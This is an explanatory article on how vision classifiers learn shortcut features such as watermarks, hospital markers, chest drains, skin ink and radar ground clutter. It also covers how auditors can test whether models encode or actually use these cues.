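# Auditing Vision Models for Shortcut Features by Concept Search

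## Shortcuts, artifacts and the parts of a vision model

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "carton". Its developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters until its labels match the ones in the collection. The program can learn to use anything in the photographs that goes with the label, whether or not it has to do with horses. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection with the task. Researchers also speak of spurious features, and of Clever Hans behaviour, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but took its answers from the questioner's body language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves "shortcut" for a cue that a model actually relies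 on. The wider sense suits an auditor, who has a list of suspected cues long before knowing which of them matter. One way to look for these cues inside a model is concept search, in which the auditor describes an artifact, usually in words, and ranks the model's internal parts by how well they match the description.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known shortcut in computer vision also concerns horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 classes. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on this benchmark. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes many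 small patches of the image, summarises their statistics in one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. The two were nearly level on "horse", with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others.

The researchers found the difference by computing heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which assigns each pixel p a share R_p of the classifier's output score f(x), called its relevance, so that Σ_p R_p = f(x). For the neural network, the pixels with high relevance were on the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier, almost all the relevance was in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag on closer inspection.

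Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed up on this case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets carried the tag, and nobody using the benchmark had noticed for almost a decade. The Fisher vector classifier stopped returning "horse" for a horse photograph when the team erased the tag, and it returned "horse" for a picture of a sports car in a meadow when they pasted the tag in. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap, which only shows where to look.

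Neural networks can also learn shortcuts. Removing the tag barely changed the output of the network in this comparison, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute partly to its earlier training on a larger and more varied collection. But *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a VGG16 neural network, trained on the same 2007 photographs, in which the watermark received high relevance for "horse". Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found that neural networks for anomaly detection can also rely on watermarks. The network that barely responded to the tag's removal had a different shortcut. Its developers had padded the photographs to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, which the network had come to use as a sign of "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by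 eye without spotting this. They found it only when they sorted the heatmaps into clusters by computer.

The copyright tag and the padding are both *artifacts*, which are things in an image that come from how someone took, marked or processed it. A shortcut can also be a real part of the scene. The same Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. An artifact that appears equally often in all classes does not become a shortcut, because it does not help predict the class.

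### Chinese characters on cartons

A second case comes from ImageNet, a far larger collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Developers have trained many of the networks in use on it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, clustered the heatmaps of a VGG16 network class by class. In the class "carton" they found two artifacts, a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and one in Latin letters at the bottom right, which also occurs in other classes. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, checked 100 randomly chosen carton images by hand and found the Chinese watermark in 42.

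They also measured how much the watermark reduced accuracy, using "carton" and the four classes that VGG16 most readily confuses with it (crate, envelope, packet and safe). Adding the watermark to a quarter of the images that did not show cartons caused a moderate drop in accuracy on these similar classes, from around 82% to 76%. Li (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that a transparent watermark of this kind lowered accuracy over ImageNet as a whole by more than 10% on average across models.

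### Why the test score does not show it

Developers normally measure a classifier on test images that it did not meet in training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. It does not catch a shortcut when the test images come from the same source as the training images and so carry the same artifact in the same places. The reason is simple arithmetic. Divide the test images into groups by class and artifact (horse with tag, horse without tag, car with tag and so on). Overall accuracy is then

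accuracy = Σ_g p_g · A_g,

where p_g is the share of test images in group g and A_g is the accuracy within that group. The groups that would expose the shortcut are those in which tag and label disagree, and in such a test set they are tiny or empty. If tagged cars make up one image in a thousand, a model that calls every one of them a horse loses a tenth of a percentage point. Meanwhile every tagged horse counts as a success, whatever the model based its answer on. Adding more test images from the same source changes nothing, because the shares p_g stay as they were.

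*Peel, Don't Whack*, a 2026 study of ways to repair shortcuts, describes a classifier of land birds and waterbirds whose training pictures had two built-in shortcuts, the background and a faint stock-photo watermark. The classifier scored 98.9% on test images with the same make-up as the training images, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where it did worst, was 66.5%. Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which artifact to sort the images by, and nobody knew that for the PASCAL horses.

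### The parts of a model

Searching inside the model requires some vocabulary. A neural network consists of *layers*. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the one before and passes on a new list, and the first layer receives the pixels. In the simplest kind, the j-th number that a layer passes on is

x_j = g(Σ_k w_jk · x_k + b_j),

a weighted sum of the incoming numbers x_k, plus a constant, put through a fixed non-linear function g (often one that turns negative values into zero). Training sets the weights w_jk and the constants b_j. The final layer gives one score per class.

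A *component* is any part of the network that an auditor can examine on its own. It may be a single neuron (one of the x_j above), a channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, or an attention head, which combines information from different patches of the image. It may also be a feature that a second network has learned from the first network's layers. A component's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, one per position, so an auditor has to reduce the grid to a single number, for example by taking its average.

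Training does not force a network to give each concept its own component. A concept may instead correspond to a *direction*, a weighted combination of a layer's activations. If a is the list of activations for an image and v is the list of weights, the image's value along that direction is v·a = Σ_i v_i a_i. Anders and colleagues obtained such a direction for an artifact by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the artifact from those of images without it. Conversely, a single component may be *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. A channel might have high activations for both Chinese characters and window blinds, and an auditor who saw only the images of blinds would give it the wrong name.

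Connecting a component with a typed description requires a *joint image-text model*, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the best known. The model converts an image and a phrase into vectors, which are lists of numbers, with the same number of entries. It is trained on captioned pictures to make the two vectors similar when the phrase fits the image. The usual measure of similarity between vectors u and t is cosine similarity, u·t / (‖u‖‖t‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

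Activations exist only for particular images, so every search depends on an *audit set*, the images on which the auditor records activations and runs tests. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, built a good one from 998 ImageNet pictures, after removing two that already had Chinese watermarks. They made four marked copies of each picture by inserting seven random characters at a random place, using a different type of character for each copy: Chinese, Latin, Hindi and numerals. For each component, they measured how well its activation alone separated the marked copies from the originals, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen marked image gives a higher activation than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means that the activation does not separate the two groups. A value near 1 means that the mark reliably raises the activation,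 and a value near 0 means that it reliably lowers it.

They ran this test on 20 ImageNet networks and found that Chinese characters raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to these characters. Latin letters mostly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket". Text is a reasonable clue for those classes, but not for brooms. Someone therefore has to judge whether the cue belongs to the task before calling sensitivity to text a fault.

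### In the data, encoded, used

An auditor who suspects an artifact can ask whether it is in the data, whether the model encodes it, and whether the model uses it. These possibilities are easy to confuse, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. A model *encodes* a concept if one can read the concept from its activations. It *uses* the concept if changing the concept changes the prediction.

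An imaginary carton classifier is trained on photographs that often have a date stamp in the corner, mostly the photographs of cartons. If the software crops every photograph to its central part before passing it to the network, no activation can depend on the stamp. The model then does not encode the stamp, even though it is in the data.

Now let the developers remove the trimming and train again. Say that the last layer before the output has just two components. The activation a₁ measures how box-like the object is, and a₂ is 1 if there is a stamp and 0 if there is not. The class score is

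s = 2a₁ + 0·a₂,

and the model answers "carton" when s exceeds 2. A search for "date stamp" would find the second component at once, and would be right that the model encodes the stamp. Yet erasing the stamp from a picture leaves s exactly where it was. The model does not use it.

Suppose one weight is different, so that s = 2a₁ + 1.5a₂. An envelope with a₁ = 0.4 then scores 0.8 without a stamp and 2.3 with one, so adding a stamp is enough to make the model classify it as a carton. The components, their activations and the search result are the same as before. In a real network, thousands of components feed into further layers, so the auditor cannot tell from a single weight whether a component affects the prediction and has to test this by experiment.

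The middle case arises with real methods. Chormai and colleagues warn that techniques for extracting concepts may return directions that have little effect on the model's output. In the watermark study, Bykov and colleagues found components sensitive to Chinese characters in the layer before the output, which shows that the networks encode the characters. They also found sensitive class scores, which shows that the characters affect the output. But a class's score can rise without exceeding the other classes' scores, so finding 285 sensitive classes does not show that the characters cause wrong answers for all 285.

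Developers often take a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet and retrain only its last layer for a new task. The network can carry over shortcuts from its original training, so an auditor who inspects only the pictures for the new task can miss their source. When Bykov and colleagues retrained DenseNet-161 in this way on Caltech-256, another photograph collection, some of the new class scores were sensitive to Chinese watermarks too. Leaving out the 0.5% of components most sensitive to the characters reduced the effect considerably, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy.

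Concept search addresses the second question, whether the model encodes the artifact, and it can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* occurs when the search points to a shortcut that the model does not use, because the component it found either responds to something else or does not affect the prediction. The developers may then spend weeks repairing a sound model, or shelve it. A *miss* occurs when the model relies on the artifact but the search does not reveal it. The model is then deployed and fails on images where the artifact is absent or appears with the wrong class.

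Even with a better ranking, methods that test for chosen concepts can measure only what the investigator already knows or expects, as Anders and colleagues point out. A search in 2010 would have found the horse tag only if someone had thought to look for a copyright mark, and hardly anyone would have thought to look for blue padding. For artifacts already on somebody's list, the remaining question is whether a search can find the shortcuts among them reliably enough for an auditor to depend on it before deployment.

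## Artifacts that medical imaging models have relied on

Published studies already identify many of the shortcut features an auditor should check for in medical images. These images can show traces of hospital procedures as well as disease. Technicians place markers beside patients to show left and right, surgeons draw on the skin around moles, and patients too ill to leave the ward get X-rays from portable machines. Because sicker patients receive different care, these traces can correlate with the diagnosis, and a model can learn them instead of the disease.

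The studies exposed the shortcut in different ways. As with the horse tag, editing the artifact in an image is the most direct test, and a heatmap is weaker evidence. A drop in accuracy at another hospital shows that something the model learned does not carry over, but does not identify what. Some researchers compared patients with and without the artifact, or varied how strongly it correlated with the disease in the training data. These comparisons can be strong evidence, though they don't involve editing the images.

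### Hospital markers in pneumonia X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH detected pneumonia with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

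The figure of 0.931 is suspicious even without Indiana. When the researchers tested the same network on each training hospital separately, the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled score was higher because the hospital itself predicts the label. Take a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. For a score with two values,

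AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity is the share of pneumonia images with the high score and specificity is the share of other images with the low one. At the prevalences above, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the rest come from the NIH, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. The researchers measured 0.861.

The team trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network did not need the token. On average, 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps came from this hospital network, and nobody in the study erased a token to see whether a pneumonia prediction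 changed. The study therefore does not show that pneumonia models rely on text in X-rays, although later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

The better evidence that the pneumonia models used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment that varied the training data. Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The sets differed only in how well the hospital predicted pneumonia, so this pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital. The exact size of the drop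 in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

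### Markers and posture in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector with 408 positive images from publications' figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did badly on images from elsewhere. Performance also fell with simpler networks, and when the test counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

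The team then swapped the laterality markers, the small letters or tokens that show which side is left or right, between one positive and one negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The swap raised the log odds of the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered those of the positive image by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

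Heatmaps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to sit at the upper border in positive images and a little lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulder region of a negative image up to the top corners, the log odds of a positive prediction rose by 6.57, which means the odds increased about 700-fold.

These edits show directly that the detector's output depends on markers and posture. However, the published figures describe individual images, so an auditor cannot tell from them how many diagnoses would change across a hospital's caseload. An *insertion test* would measure this by adding the artifact to many images that lack it and counting how many predictions change to the suspected class.

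The detectors probably also used some genuine signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. It altered markers and image borders, but it also changed the opacity of the lungs, which COVID-19 increases. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for a minority of the detectors' performance.

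Image quality can also separate the classes. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This shows that the cue is present in COVIDx, but not whether models trained on it rely on the cue.

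### Chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A model that relies on drains to detect pneumothorax will therefore find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, but may miss untreated patients, who are in danger.

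*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

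The researchers did not remove drains from any images, so this gap could have several explanations. For instance, labels may be more reliable for treated patients, or a pneumothorax that needs a drain may be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes these explanations less likely. In two large chest X-ray collections, the pneumothorax model gave higher scores to images with drains for both men and women, whether or not the label was pneumothorax. A large pneumothorax cannot explain a high score in a patient who does not have one, although some of these patients may have had one until shortly before the X-ray.

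Testing at a second hospital is unlikely to expose this shortcut, because doctors there use chest drains too. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how a dataset was sampled. The link between drains and pneumothorax exists in the world because it comes from ordinary medical practice. The COVID-19 markers are a product of sampling, since they are no longer associated with the disease in images from other sources. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a model exploiting common medical practice could do well at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about patient sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks can recognise at hospitals they were not trained on.

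### Scanners and patients in hip X-rays

Some cues leave no mark that a person could point to in the image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They passed the images through a network trained on everyday photographs and fitted simple classifiers to its output. The classifiers predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78. They also predicted all 19 other variables that the team tried, five about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

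To test whether the fracture classifier used these variables, the researchers kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and chose images without fractures from patients who resembled the fracture patients. If the two groups have the same mix of ages, scanners and so on, recognising an old patient or a particular scanner no longer helps the classifier detect fractures.

| Images without fractures matched on | AUC for fracture |
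|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the classifier relied mainly on the patient and hospital variables. The test does not show which of them mattered most, because it balanced them together.

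The clearest case of a model that hardly used such cues comes from the same paper. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed at another hospital. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched images. A model that depended on the recorded variables would have done worse on the matched images, but fewer variables were available for matching, so this model could still have used an unrecorded one. Gale's team had trained their network on hip X-rays, whereas the classifier that failed used features from everyday photographs. Perhaps a model that detects the fracture itself relies less on scanner cues, though one comparison between two hospitals is not enough to establish that. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that Gale's model still did worse on subtle fractures, detecting 90.0% of them compared with 98.1% of fractures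 overall.

### Ink, rulers and plasters on skin

Photographs of suspicious moles often include a surgeon's ink marks, a ruler for scale or a plaster. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues published a clinical study of ink marks in *JAMA Dermatology*. According to *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019), Winkler's team compared a network's predictions on inked photographs with its predictions after they cropped the ink out, and found that the network was biased towards calling marked moles melanoma.

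A later clinical study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), applied a similar idea to rulers, using a melanoma network already on the market. The researchers digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas. The lesion is identical in every version, so any change in the network's output must come from the bar. An auditor with image-editing software can copy this design for most visible artifacts.

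Because the images behind the two clinical studies are proprietary, *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) recreated the bias with public photographs. It removed photographs of ink-marked benign lesions from the training data and duplicated those of ink-marked malignant lesions, and it did the same for photographs containing rulers. More copies made the bias stronger. This is a convenient way to produce a model with a known fault, but it does not show how common the fault is in models trained on unaltered collections.

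It is less clear whether models rely on artifacts in unaltered collections. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, marked seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 images from a public archive: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and plasters. Each had only a modest correlation with malignancy, but networks could detect them easily, with AUCs from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and plasters. Even when a black box hid 90% of the pixels, the AUC for plasters was 0.979. A network trained on such images could therefore encode plasters well even though they would be of little use for diagnosis. The researchers did not test reliance on plasters separately.

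They tested strong correlations with "trap sets", in which the artifacts were correlated with malignancy in the training images and with the opposite label in the test images. Two standard networks had AUCs of 0.526 and 0.447 on these test images, compared with 0.785 and 0.722 on a separate atlas of skin images. So the networks learned to use the artifacts when these were strongly correlated with the label in training.

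Something outside the lesion also helps networks trained on the unaltered archive. In earlier work, the same group had covered the lesion with a black box that hid at least 70% of the image, and networks trained and tested on these images still had an AUC of 0.711. When Bissoto and colleagues also replaced the background with an average of the training images, the AUC dropped to 0.598. The seven artifacts might each contribute a little, but the researchers think the more likely cause is small differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see and auditors would therefore not list.

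Pfau and colleagues report mixed results on ink. They trained networks on 12,563 skin photographs, with ink present in 48% of ordinary moles, 58% of melanomas and 76% of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). The AUC was 0.744 on images with ink and 0.773 on images without. A network trained on data with equal amounts of ink in every class scored 0.746 with ink and 0.744 without. Judging by these AUCs alone, ink seems to have little effect.

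But when the team replaced everything except the ink, including the lesion, with a uniform colour, 52% of the first network's predictions stayed the same. The network trained on balanced data changed its answer to the catch-all class "Other" for 79% of the images. This suggests that the first network relied on ink to some extent, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a classifier must give some answer even to a nearly blank picture. A second set of pictures with the ink removed too would have shown how many of the unchanged answers were due to the ink.

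### Whether newer models still do it

These studies date from 2018 to 2021, apart from the later work on drains and image quality, and both networks and training methods have changed since. Recent experiments indicate that the problem persists when an unwanted cue is correlated with disease in the training data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways of preventing shortcuts. In one task, models were trained on 100,014 X-rays to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with patient sex as the unwanted cue. How much the models relied on shortcuts depended on how strongly the cue and disease were correlated in training, and the preventive methods improved performance when the correlation was strong. The best results came from both rebalancing the training data and making the network store the disease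 and the cue in separate parts of its internal representation.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, studied the same pairing of effusion and sex, as well as Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. Their method, OSCAR, compares the audited model with a model trained on data balanced by sex and a model trained to predict sex. It makes heatmaps for all three, divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by importance and combines the rankings over the test set. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the sex model's ranking than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model has probably learned features connected with sex. The correlations between rankings followed the strength of the association between disease and sex in the training data, and could be used to distinguish cues in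 one place from cues spread across the image.

The correlations are based on heatmaps, so they would not by themselves prove reliance. But the researchers then weakened the influence of the regions they had identified, which reduced the disadvantage of the worst-served group. Achara and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always make their predictions unfair.

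The evidence is weaker for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them into one summary vector. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, measured the cosine similarity between this vector and each patch in breast ultrasound images. A standard transformer classified the images reliably, but its highest similarities could be outside the lesion, while those of ResNet-50, an older type of network, tended to be inside it. The researchers interpret this as reliance on background shortcuts. However, the patches in a transformer exchange information, so the vector for a background patch may contain information about the lesion. Editing the background and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a much better test.

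These are all research models trained on public datasets. They show that recent methods alone do not prevent shortcuts, but an auditor cannot infer from them how many products in hospitals today rely on shortcuts.

### Which artifacts a search could find

To search by typed description, an auditor needs a cue that someone can name. It also helps if people can see the cue, because the captions used to train a joint image-text model mostly describe visible things, and because the auditor has to judge whether the images that activate a component share it. A cue confined to one part of the image is also easier to check, since the auditor can erase it or paste it into other images.

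Ink, rulers, plasters and laterality markers meet all of these conditions. A chest drain has a name and is visible, but it is a thin line whose position varies, and it can resemble other tubes and wires. Shoulder height is harder because every chest X-ray taken for this purpose is likely to include some of the shoulders. A component that matches "shoulders" may therefore be harmless, and the description doesn't specify where the shoulders are in the picture.

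A visible artifact may not correspond to a feature the network has learned. Bissoto and colleagues looked at which skin images their network treated as similar and found that it grouped them by oval outlines rather than by dark corners or ink. Those outlines could come from either artifact, from gel bubbles or from the edge of a large lesion. A search for "ink" could return a weak match in such a network even if ink affects its diagnoses.

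The scanner model, the hospital and the patient's sex are easy to name, but no single visible mark in an image identifies them. Searching for a scanner by name is unlikely to help, because few captions would mention it. Hospital records usually contain these facts, though, so an auditor can sort the images by scanner or sex and look for a direction in the activations that separates the groups. Whether such a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Age affects the risk of a hip fracture, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age gains nothing from a model that only estimates it from the X-ray.

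Sharpness, contrast and similar signal properties are harder still to audit, since they affect the whole image and records seldom mention them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that sorting test images by recorded attributes misses failures related to these properties, and that clustering a network's activations may not help either, because training encourages the network to ignore nuisance variations. It makes sense to measure these properties in the pixels and compare the model's errors at different values.

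| Artifact | Evidence that models used it | Searchability |
|---|---|---|
| Laterality marker | Direct for COVID-19: DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers and the scores changed. For pneumonia, only heatmaps from a network that predicts hospitals | Good: easy to name, visible, usually near a corner |
| Ink on skin | Direct in Winkler's cropping study, mixed in Pfau and colleagues | Good: easy to name, visible, near the lesion |
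| Ruler or scale bar | Direct test on a marketed product, with bars added to the same lesions | Good: easy to name and visible, position varies |
| Plaster | Networks detect it easily, but Bissoto and colleagues did not test its use separately | Good: easy to name, visible, covers a distinct area |
| Chest drain | Indirect: lower AUC without a drain, higher scores with one | Fair: easy to name and visible, but thin and variable in position |
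| Shoulder height | Direct: moving the shoulders changed a COVID-19 score | Poor by words: visible, but the cue is a position and not an object |
| Hospital of origin | Indirect but strong: Zech and colleagues varied its link with pneumonia in training | Poor by words, better with images sorted by hospital: spread over most of the image |
| Scanner model | Indirect: matching on patient and hospital variables together removed all predictive power in one hip model and none in another | Poor by words, better with images sorted by scanner: no single visible mark |
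| Patient sex | Indirect: reliance grew with its link to the disease in training | Poor by words, better with images sorted by sex: people may not see it, and it may be in one region or spread out |
| Sharpness and contrast | Present in one COVID-19 collection, use not shown by that test | Poor by words: slight differences over the whole image, easier to measure directly |
| Unknown differences in equipment | Suspected in skin images, because networks did better than chance with the lesion hidden | None by words: nobody can name the cue |

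## Artifacts that satellite and radar models have relied on

In aircraft and satellite images, the shortcuts that researchers have measured mostly lie around the object that the model should classify, such as the grass around a vehicle or the neighboring houses around a house. These images rarely contain a separate object, like a surgeon's ruler, that a model could use as a shortcut. The best measurements come from radar images of vehicles, because researchers know where the vehicle is and can blank it out.

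### The ground around the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from an aircraft or satellite and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses did not reach. Radar engineers call the speckled echo from the ground *clutter*.

MSTAR has been the main test of vehicle recognition for more than 25 years. It is a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that two US defence agencies released in the 1990s. Each image, called a chip, is a small square with one vehicle at the centre. Under the standard protocol, developers train a network on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle (the radar beam's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test it on 3,203 chips taken at 15°. Recent networks classify about 99% of the test chips correctly.

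The ground in these chips differs from one vehicle type to another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the sites were all flat grassland, but that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it reflects radar. They measured the signal-to-clutter ratio,

SCR = 20 log₁₀(m_vehicle / m_clutter),

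where m is the average pixel value in a region. The ratio varied between vehicle types and followed much the same pattern in the training and test chips, so it helps to predict the label in both. The details of the collection that might explain this are not public. Presumably each vehicle stood in one place while the aircraft flew around it, which would give all its chips the same patch of ground.

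Researchers have known for two decades that models can use background clutter to recognize vehicles in radar images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces this finding to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter shared between training and test chips. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Belloni and colleagues blanked out regions of the chips given to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle. Blanked chips look unlike anything in the training data, so the blanking itself may account for part of these drops. Geng and colleagues ran a fairer test by replacing the clutter in the test chips with other clutter, and accuracy still fell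 to between 50% and 60%.

Li and colleagues estimated how much each region contributes to the score for the correct class. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a region over all the combinations of regions that could already be visible. For clutter (C), vehicle (V) and shadow (S), the contribution of clutter is

φ(C) = ⅓[f(C) − f(∅)] + ⅙[f(CV) − f(V)] + ⅙[f(CS) − f(S)] + ⅓[f(CVS) − f(VS)],

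where f is the score when only the listed regions are visible and noise fills the rest. Clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks, and in four of them it exceeded the vehicle's share. When the researchers rescaled the clutter so that the signal-to-clutter ratio no longer differed systematically between classes, its share fell, but large networks continued to use it. They attribute this to the texture of the ground, which rescaling does not change.

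### Training with the vehicle removed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a larger dataset to replace MSTAR. Its images, taken by drone, show 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. One weakness they saw in MSTAR was a "pseudo-correlation between target and background". Shaya tested whether the new dataset also has this correlation.

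The experiment used ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on four versions of the chips. The first was the full chip. In the background-only version, a square of zeros covered the vehicle, and in the target-only version, zeros covered everything outside that square. The last version, mask position only, contained no radar data, only a map of the square's position. This control was needed because the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre. If trucks tended to sit lower in the chip than cars, the square's position would help to identify them. The square was the same size in every chip of a collection, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle.

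The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns come from networks trained only on sandstone and bare soil.

| Version of the chip | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, unused chips from the training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
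| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | – | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, the blank square covered the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 chip, and the networks reached 73.3% accuracy from the remaining 16-pixel frame. The newer collection has the same weakness. Accuracy there was 63.3%, which is 25 times the rate for guessing, and the position of the square accounts for very little of it. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each chip using only its visible pixels. This removes most differences in overall brightness, so the networks probably identified the ground by its texture.

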